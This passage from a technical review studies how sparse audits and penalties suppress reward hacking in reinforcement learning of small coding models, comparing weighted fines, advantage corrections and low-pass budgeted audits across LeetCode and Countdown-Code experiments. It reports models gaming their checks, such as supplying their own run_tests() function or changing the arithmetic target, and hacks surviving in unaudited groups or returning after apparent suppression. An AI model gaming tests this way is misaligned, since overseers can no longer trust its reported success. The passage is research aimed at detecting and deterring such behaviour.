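where ê is the current estimate and the trainer adjusts λ to stay within budget.

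In the example, a floor of 5% would reserve about half the audits across the two classes. With a floor of 1%, a trainer who wrongly believed that unflagged outputs contained almost no hacks might audit only 1% of them, and those outputs would then add about 14 to the variance. With a floor of 5%, the same mistake would add less than 3. The estimates also go out of date as the policy changes, so the floor matters more in training than in a comparison of fixed systems.

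Ao and colleagues found in simulations that targeted audits cut total costs by 48% to 50% compared with uniform ones. They were trying to find the best of several systems, so the saving may not carry over to policy gradients.

### Correcting normalized advantages

The methods above match a full audit only if the trainer doesn't divide by a standard deviation that depends on the audited rewards. Sakib, Ahmed and Rahman (October 2026) avoid this problem in the blog post *Audit the Group, Not the Patch*. According to Li and colleagues, the method computes the normalized advantages first and corrects them afterwards. The post estimates training signals for coding agents without training any model.

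For each group, the trainer computes an advantage Aᵢ from the cheap rewards. It then audits the whole group with probability q. If it does, it also computes the advantage Aᵢ* that output i would have under a full audit. With Z equal to 1 for an audited group and 0 otherwise, the corrected advantage is

Âᵢ = Aᵢ + (Z/q)(Aᵢ* − Aᵢ).

Both Aᵢ and Aᵢ* are fixed once the policy has sampled the group, even though each involves a division by a standard deviation. The only random quantity is Z, and Âᵢ is linear in it. Since Z/q averages 1,

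E[Âᵢ] = Aᵢ + (Aᵢ* − Aᵢ) = Aᵢ*.

The variance of Z/q is (1 − q)/q, so

Var(Âᵢ) = ((1 − q)/q)(Aᵢ* − Aᵢ)².

In the typical group of two hacks, two correct solutions and four failures, this gives the following advantages:

| Output | Cheap rewards only | Full audit | Corrected, audited at q = 0.1 | Corrected, audited at q = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hack | +0.94 | −1.32 | −21.6 | −225 |
| Correct solution | +0.94 | +1.32 | +4.8 | +40 |
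| Failure | −0.94 | 0 | +8.4 | +93 |

At q = 0.1, a hack's advantage stays at +0.94 in nine groups out of ten and moves to −21.6 in the other, for an average of −1.32. The method removes the bias that comes from dividing by the standard deviation, but its corrections are still large and rare. Unlike with a weighted fine, a heavier fine cannot increase the noise without limit. A normalized advantage in a group of eight stays between −2.47 and +2.47, so Aᵢ* and Aᵢ differ by at most 4.95.

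The trainer must not normalize the corrected advantages again. In the audited group at q = 0.1, this would shrink the hack's advantage from −21.6 to −1.6. The hack's average advantage would then be about +0.68, so training would encourage hacking. Li and colleagues switched off the trainer's normalization for this reason. Subtracting the group mean again changes nothing, because the corrected advantages already sum to zero. The ratio clip, gradient clipping and Adam still act on the result, and the correction does not protect the fine from them.

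The method also requires auditing every passing output in a selected group. If a group has k passing outputs, its expected number of audits is qk. Let D² be the expected sum of the group's squared advantage changes. By the same argument as before, for a fixed expected total number of audits, the total variance of the advantages is lowest when q is proportional to D/√k.

For the typical group, D² is 14 and k is 4. For a group with one passing output and seven failures, D² is 28 if the passing output is a hack and 0 if it isn't. If both are equally likely, the expected D² is also 14, but auditing this group takes a quarter as much work, so its best audit probability is twice as high.

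The best audit probabilities depend on where the hacks are. Sakib and colleagues favored auditing groups with more passing outputs to reduce variance, while Li and colleagues tested a rule that audits such groups with lower probability. Li and colleagues chose the rule's weights using 1,000 sampled groups in which they had checked every passing output, and set a minimum audit probability of 0.1.

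### Capped and self-normalized weights

A trainer who only wants to discourage hacking may not need an unbiased gradient. The expected penalty has to exceed the gain from hacking, but it doesn't have to equal the 2 points that a full audit would impose, so the trainer can shrink the largest weights.

With *capped weights*, the trainer replaces 1/p with a limit W whenever 1/p exceeds W. If every output has the same audit probability, the cap only lowers the penalty. The penalty's average and standard deviation shrink by the same factor, so the signal is no easier to detect.

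A cap is more useful when audit probabilities vary. In the detector example with rates of 82% and 2%, the weights are 1.2 and 50. A cap of 30 lowers the expected fine for an unflagged hack to 0.02 · 30 · 2 = 1.2, which is still more than the hack's gain of 1. The variance due to the audit draw falls from 7.11 to 2.60. The average reward stays at −1 for a flagged hack but rises to −0.2 for an unflagged one, so training pushes less strongly against the hacks that the detector misses. With a cap below 25, unflagged hacks would again have a positive average reward.

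*Self-normalized weights* divide by the actual sum of the weights instead of its expected value. Suppose a batch has 128 passing outputs and p = 0.1, so the expected number of audits is 12.8. If only 10 audits occur, each represents 12.8 outputs instead of 10, and the fine rises from 20 to 25.6. This removes the noise caused by variation in the number of audits. If half of the passing outputs are hacks, it roughly halves the variance of the batch's total penalty, about as much as predicting the average audited reward would.

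With equal audit probabilities, the expected fine is correct in any batch with at least one audit. If the trainer audits n of N passing outputs, each hack has an n/N chance of being audited and a weight of N/n, so the two factors cancel. The bias comes from batches with no audits. At p = 0.01, these make up 28% of batches, and the expected fine drops from 2 to 1.45. Skipping these batches would not favor hacking, because the decision depends on how many outputs the trainer audits and not on what it finds, but it would discard more than a quarter of the data.

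Unequal audit probabilities create a different bias. Suppose 13 of the 128 passing outputs are flagged, and the audit rates are again 82% for flagged outputs and 2% for the rest. In about one batch in ten, the trainer audits no unflagged output. The roughly 11 audited flagged outputs then represent the whole batch, so their weights rise from 1.2 to about 12. In those batches, hacks that the detector flags get penalties ten times too large, and hacks that it misses get none.

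### Charging every output a predicted fine

A trainer can avoid audit noise altogether by using audits only to fit a predictor. If the predictor gives an output a probability c of being a hack, the trainer subtracts 2c from that output's reward, whether or not the output is audited. Every batch then discourages the hacks that the predictor detects, including batches where an audit would have caught nothing.

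But a hack still gets more reward than an honest failure if its predicted probability of being a hack is below one half. In the sorting task, suppose early audits show that 90% of passing programs with a plain table of answers are hacks, and that 20% of those with a helper function are. The predictor gives every program in a class the same probability, so a passing program with a table gets −0.8 and one with a helper function gets +0.6. A hack with its table inside a helper function therefore does better than an honest failure, even though both predictions were accurate when the trainer fitted them.

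Refitting the predictor on newer audits helps, but it can also penalize correct programs. If hacks grow to 80% of passing programs with helper functions, the updated predictor gives all such programs −0.6, including the correct ones. To avoid this, the predictor would have to learn to distinguish the hacks from the correct programs.

The collapse in the arithmetic experiment is another example of a policy exploiting a predicted reward used on its own. However, that reward included a deliberate copying bonus, so the result is weak evidence of how often such errors arise naturally. In a simpler memory task from *Decision-Observable Reinforcement Learning*, a predictor refitted on checked outcomes during training did as well as the unbiased correction.

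The safer option is to keep the predicted fine and also correct it with weighted audits. For both kinds of program, the average reward is then −1 again for a hack and +1 for a correct solution. For programs with a table, the average squared error falls from 3.6 under a weighted fine to 0.36, so most of their audit noise disappears. For programs with helper functions, it falls only from 0.8 to 0.64. At p = 0.01, an audit of one of these programs still lowers the reward by 160 if it catches a hack and raises it by 40 if the solution is correct.

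## Coding experiments with weighted, fixed and full-audit penalties

Wang and colleagues found that rare, severe audits did worse than frequent, mild ones, but their design could not separate the effect of noise from that of a change in the average reward. Li and colleagues ran a cleaner test that changed the noise while keeping the expected update fixed. It was part of a larger set of coding experiments comparing weighted penalties, fixed penalties and full audits.

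### The two environments

Khalifa, Khan and colleagues (2026) built the arithmetic environment in *Countdown-Code*. The model gets several numbers and a target, and has to write an expression that uses each number once and equals the target. The problem and the test are in separate files, and the model can cheat by changing either. Khalifa and colleagues trained eight models with the test result as the main reward, and only two learned to hack. One was Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, which ended up hacking about 60% of the time, always by changing the target to a number it could reach. Li and colleagues used this model.

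The LeetCode environment comes from the blog post *Steering RL Training* (2025). The prompt mentions only the name of the test function, run_tests(). Before training, Qwen3-4B almost never tried to supply its own version of the function (0.09% of outputs), but it learned this hack within about 100 steps in every run without countermeasures.

Li and colleagues began both experiments after hacking had emerged:

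| | LeetCode | Countdown-Code |
|---|---|---|
| Model | Qwen3-4B | Qwen2.5-3B |
| Trained parameters | A small added set (LoRA) | All |
| Outputs per step | 16 prompts, 16 each | 32 prompts, 8 each |
| Reward for a pass | 3.5 | 1.2 |
| Reward for a well-formed failure | 0.5 | 0.2 |
| Hacks at the start | 24.2% | 25.4% |
| Usual audit budget, as a share of passing outputs | 33% | 28% |
| Gradient updates per step | 1 | 2 |

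Each run lasted 40 steps, and "late hacking" below means the average hack rate over the last ten steps. Both setups used AdamW and clipped gradients to a maximum norm of 1. Li and colleagues preregistered the main measure and decision rule for every comparison. The main comparisons have three seeds, but many of the others have only one.

### A fine of twice the gain

Let a be the reward for a pass and b the reward for a failure. In most runs with a fixed fine, a caught hack received

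2b − a,

which Li and colleagues call the *reflected penalty*. It is as far below the failure reward as a pass is above it. This gives −2.5 in LeetCode, −0.8 in Countdown-Code and −1 in the running example. The fine is 2(a − b), or twice what a hack gains.

To see why they chose this value, suppose every passing output in a group is a hack and the trainer audits them all. The hacks' rewards drop from a to 2b − a and the failures stay at b, so every reward r becomes 2b − r. The standard deviation stays the same and every advantage changes sign, so training pushes against the hacks exactly as hard as it would have pushed toward them without the audit. If a caught hack received b instead, all rewards would be equal and all advantages would be zero, so the audit would stop training from reinforcing the hacks but would not discourage them.

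The size of the penalty mattered even when Li and colleagues audited every passing output in LeetCode. When caught hacks received the failure reward, late hacking was 21.1%, 1.4% and 8.4% in three seeds. With the reflected penalty, it was zero in all three. The smaller penalty also left many outputs that supplied their own tests, up to 43% in one seed. Some of these also contained a correct solution, so they passed the audit and kept their full reward, which continued to reinforce the behavior.

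*Steering RL Training* reports that hacking was near 0% after 200 steps in three seeds, with a penalty only as large as the reward for passing. But in that experiment the trainer penalized every hack from the start, when the model hardly ever hacked. Preventing hacking may require a smaller penalty than removing it after the model has learned it.

With random audits, a fine of twice the gain should deter hacking only if the audit rate is above one half. At a 33% rate in LeetCode, the expected fine is 0.33 · 6, or about 2, which is less than the gain of 3. Random audits did fail at this rate. Late hacking was 46% to 56% when the trainer audited single outputs and 36% to 52% when it audited whole groups, compared with 53% in a run without audits.

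### Auditing groups with few passes first

The fixed fine did work when Li and colleagues chose the audits differently. In their method, *low-pass budgeted audits* (LB), the trainer audits whole groups in a batch, starting with those in which the fewest outputs passed the initial check, until it has used its budget. If the next group is too large for the remaining budget, the trainer audits it with a probability equal to that remaining budget divided by the group's number of passes.

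The method targets the hacks that training reinforces most. In a group of K outputs with k passes, where all other outputs earn the failure reward, the normalized advantage of a pass is

√((K − 1)(K − k) / (Kk)).

With K = 16, a hack's normalized advantage is 3.75 if it is the only pass, 1.68 if it is one of four passes and 0.56 if it is one of twelve. Auditing an output takes the same effort regardless, so audits are most useful in groups with few passes. LB audits every hack in a selected group with probability 1, so a fine of twice the gain is enough.

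Li and colleagues prove that LB gives the lowest expected hack mass among methods that audit whole groups, select them by pass count alone and use one fixed fine. They assume that an audit is never more valuable in a group with more passes.

In LeetCode, LB reduced late hacking to at most 0.16% in all three seeds. It used about 1,350 audits per run, compared with about 2,600 for random groups, because the budget is a share of passing outputs and shrinks as hacks disappear. In Countdown-Code, late hacking was 0.08% with LB and 50.1% with random groups (one seed).

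LB violates the condition that every hack must have some chance of being audited. Hacks in groups with many passes keep their full reward, and the method relies on penalties for similar hacks elsewhere to suppress them. This can fail once hacking has spread. In one LeetCode run, the trainer audited the eight groups with the fewest passes at each step but gave caught hacks only the failure reward, and late hacking was 46.4%. In the runs with this smaller penalty, the share of hacks in groups with at least 12 passes rose from about half to over 80%, and the groups with the fewest passes then contained no more hacks than randomly chosen groups.

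Late hacking also depended on the starting point. With a budget of 20%, LB held late hacking below 0.3% in two LeetCode runs that started from step 80 of unaudited training, but late hacking was 31.3% in a run that started from step 120.

Two variants were each run once in Countdown-Code. The first used the true labels to decide which groups to audit, and matched LB with 648 audits instead of 1,403. A real trainer wouldn't have those labels in advance, but the result suggests that a good detector could save many audits. The second tested what the unaudited groups contribute by training only on the audited ones. It also removed hacking, but the model's responses grew so long that 34% of those to held-out problems gave no answer.

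### Weighted fines and the division by the standard deviation

The weighted fines in Countdown-Code had the same target as the reflected penalty. They worked much better without the division by the group's standard deviation. Late hacking was 0.82% without it and 19.06% with it, in one run each. The model began at about 25%, so the fines still had some effect in the normalized run. This roughly matches the earlier calculation for four hacks and four failures, in which weighted audits bring the expected hack mass to about zero but not below it. The normalized run solved slightly more training problems by the end, 42.5% compared with 38.7%. With a single seed this could be chance, but normalization also dampens the noise from rare fines.

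Li and colleagues also tried weighting with the failure reward as the target, so that a hack earned the same on average as an honest failure. The expected fine was then 1, which only equaled the gain from hacking. With this target, training discourages hacking only in groups where correct solutions raise the average reward. Late hacking was 14.7%.

### What the noise cost

With the reflected penalty as the target and no division, weighted fines kept late hacking below 1% in all three seeds. But the resulting models solved fewer of the 1,000 held-out problems than models trained with LB. In two of the seeds, LB solved about 52%, while weighted fines solved about 41% and 45%. The table shows how many percentage points LB was ahead of three alternatives:

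| Compared with LB | Seed 1 | Seed 2 | Seed 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weighted fines on single outputs | 6.1 | 11.8 | 7.3 |
| Weighted correction of whole groups' advantages | 8.0 | 11.5 | 10.0 |
| Full audit with the reflected penalty | −2.1 | 0.0 | 2.2 |

Unlike the weighted fines, LB used the division, but this does not explain the gap between them. Li and colleagues tested LB without the division on held-out problems in two seeds, and it did about 2 points better than with the division.

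The group-level correction from the previous section has the same expected advantages as a full audit, so the two should have trained equally good models if only the expected update mattered. The full audit stayed within about two points of LB, so targeting the full-audit update was not the problem. The difference must come from the randomness of the estimate and from how the trainer distributed its audits.

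In the earlier example of a group with four hacks and four failures, a full audit gives every hack an advantage of −0.94. With the correction at an audit rate of 28%, each hack gets +0.94 if the trainer skips the group and −5.75 if it audits the group. The failures get the opposite values, so in an audited group training reinforces four wrong answers about six times as strongly as it would under a full audit. This might be one way the noise reduces accuracy, but Li and colleagues did not identify which part of the randomness is responsible. Gradient clipping, AdamW and the two updates per batch could also contribute.

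A further run changed only how audits were allocated, using the rule from the previous section, which audits groups with few passes more often but leaves the expected advantages unchanged. With almost the same number of audits, held-out accuracy rose by 6.8 points, to 1.2 points below LB. This is good evidence that allocation matters, although it comes from one seed. The comparison also favors this method because the audit count excludes 5,250 additional checks that Li and colleagues used to help choose its probabilities.

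Cut-off answers are another possible explanation for the gap. The software stopped responses at 2,048 tokens, which cut off 3.3% to 13.9% of answers after training with weighted penalties, compared with 0.2% to 1.6% after LB. Li and colleagues let the models continue every cut-off answer to 4,096 tokens. Only 9 of 1,779 became correct, and LB remained 6.1 to 11.7 points ahead. With the group-level correction, 23.4% of answers in the first seed were unreadable, nearly all because they hit the limit, but only 7 of 1,863 became correct when continued. The gap was larger in the other two seeds, where few answers were unreadable.

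The loss might shrink with longer training. In the arithmetic experiment from *Decision-Observable Reinforcement Learning*, the noise mostly slowed learning. Weighting the whole true reward at a 5% checking rate gave lower average accuracy during training than checking everything (90.1% vs. 96.7%), but nearly the same final accuracy. Li and colleagues stopped training after 40 steps, too early to tell slower learning from a lasting loss.

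The LeetCode experiments did not show the same loss of accuracy. The group-level correction brought late hacking to 0.1%, 3.4% and 0.2% in three seeds, and held-out accuracy did not differ detectably from LB. But accuracy in LeetCode hardly changed even when about half of all outputs were hacks, so this comparison would probably have missed a moderate loss.

### When a larger fine helps

If the audit budget is too small, an obvious response is to increase the fine. Li and colleagues tested this with LB in LeetCode at a budget of 10%, and compared it with increasing the correction after normalization:

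| Treatment of caught hacks | Late hacking |
|---|---|
| Reward of −2.5 | 40.2% and 45.0% (two seeds) |
| Reward of −11.5 | 7.9% |
| Reward of −2.5, change in normalized advantages multiplied by 3.1 | 0.04% |
| Group-level correction with random groups | 0.82% |

Under the heavier fine, hacking fell to 2.0% around steps 16 to 20 but rose back to 10.2% in the last five steps. When Li and colleagues continued the run with a fresh optimizer, hacking reached 44.9% within ten steps.

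The size of the fine has so little influence because the advantages are divided by the standard deviation. In a fully audited group that contains only hacks and failures, any hack reward below the failure reward produces the same normalized advantages, so −0.25, −2.5 and −11.5 are equivalent apart from the tiny constant in the denominator. A larger fine changes the normalized advantages only in groups that also contain correct solutions, and its effect there saturates. Consistent with this, a reward of −0.25 also suppressed hacking at the 33% budget (one seed), although it is only 0.75 points below the failure reward.

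Multiplying the change after normalization avoids this limit. Li and colleagues chose the factor of 3.1 by comparing how much the hack mass changed at the start of training under a full audit and under LB. Because hacking disappeared quickly, the run needed 456 audits, compared with 801 in an LB run with the ordinary penalty and the same 10% budget.

The heavier fine worked better when the trainer applied it to single outputs rather than whole groups. In another pair of LeetCode experiments, Li and colleagues audited 40% of passing outputs at random, either one at a time or in whole groups, and gave caught hacks a reward of −11.5. Inverse-probability weighting with a target of −2.5 would assign the same reward, since 3.5 − 6/0.4 = −11.5. The expected fine is 6, twice the gain from hacking.

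Late hacking was 39 and 32 points lower in two seeds when the trainer audited single outputs instead of whole groups. Whole-group audits did not suppress hacking in either seed, while single-output audits suppressed it in one and left it at 13.7% in the other. These results agree with the hack-mass calculation in the section on advantage normalization, where spreading heavy penalties over many groups worked better. That calculation slightly favored whole-group audits when a caught hack received a reward of 0. In training with that reward, whole-group audits averaged 1.2 points less hacking across three seeds, but the difference was too small to distinguish from chance.

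### Predicting a run from its hack mass

The sign of the hack mass at the starting checkpoint was a good guide to the level of late hacking. Li and colleagues predicted that late hacking would fall below 2% if the hack mass was negative and stay at 10% or more if it was positive. The prediction was correct in 33 of 39 runs, including 13 of the 16 for which they had recorded it in advance.

The size of the hack mass was less informative. In the run from step 120, LB was compared with a rule that could audit only part of a group and chose the number of audits to make the hack mass as negative as possible. This rule produced a more negative hack mass than LB, but late hacking was 47.8%, compared with 31.3% under LB.

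One possible cause is that chance decides which of several similar hacks in a group receives the penalty. Li and colleagues measured how much this made the push on hacking vary in a single update. The typical variation was 0.85 to 2.2 times the average push under the partial audits. It was zero under LB, because the trainer audits either every passing output in a group or, except in the last group, none. Li and colleagues could not show that this noise caused the worse result.

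### Projected audit correction

Moya and colleagues tested *Projected audit correction* on Qwen2-0.5B, again training only a small set of added parameters. This method, described earlier, estimates the hack gradient, removes the part that would affect the acceptance rate, and subtracts the rest from the update. Each prompt in their digit-replacement task included a hint with only the last two digits correct, so copying the hint passed the quick check.

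At the start, 30.5% of answers to test prompts were correct and 39.1% were hacks. Plain GRPO lowered the share of correct answers to 2.2%, while the projected correction, with a quarter of accepted outputs audited, raised it to 95.2%. The projection sped up learning but did not improve the final result. Under full auditing, average accuracy after five rounds was 85.0% with the projection and 65.6% without it.

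Li and colleagues got a very different result when they tried the method in Countdown-Code. The original projection ruined the policy within one step when they trained all parameters, so they adapted it to the way AdamW scales each parameter. At a 28% audit rate, late hacking was 64.8% with the adapted projection and 15.2% without it. Only 18.1% of outputs were correct with the projection. Each result comes from a single run.

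The audit rates were similar, so rarer audits cannot explain the difference. The strength of the correction may explain part of it. Moya and colleagues made every correction at least as long as the optimizer's own step, while Li and colleagues chose its size using a separate model state. The method works only if the correction outweighs the proxy reward's push toward hacking, and in the adapted version the correction may have been too weak.

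The projection may also suit the digit task better. It is designed to preserve the growth in accepted outputs, so the policy has to replace hacks with correct answers. The policy could do this in the digit task, where the trained model's answers were nearly all both accepted and correct. In Countdown-Code, LB had removed almost all hacks by the end of the same seed, but only 43% of outputs were correct. Many hacks there probably had to become honest failures, and the projection works against the drop in acceptance rate that this causes. The much lower hack rate without the projection fits this explanation.

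### Longer runs, rarer audits and unreliable checks

All of these models have at most 4 billion parameters, and the runs are short. Run length matters because a fine of 15 seemed to have solved the problem at step 20, but the model was hacking in almost half of its outputs soon after step 40. Li and colleagues did not test whether hacking would also return after LB or weighted fines in longer training.

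The audit rates were also fairly high. Weighted fines on single outputs used a rate of 28% in Countdown-Code, and the lowest rate for any method was 10%, in LeetCode. By the earlier variance formula, a 1% audit rate would add almost 40 times as much variance to a weighted fine as the 28% rate, which already came with a loss of accuracy in Countdown-Code.

The audits in these experiments were reliable and easy to run, which made the full-audit comparison possible. *Steering RL Training* provides some evidence about fallible checks. When the trainer checked every output but flipped 10% of the verdicts, hacking still averaged 15% with penalties and took over in one of three runs. A *probe*, a simple classifier that reads the model's internal activations, was right only 80% of the time during training, yet penalties based on it held hacking at 0%. Overall accuracy therefore does not determine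 whether a check is good enough for training, and the kinds of mistakes it makes may matter more.
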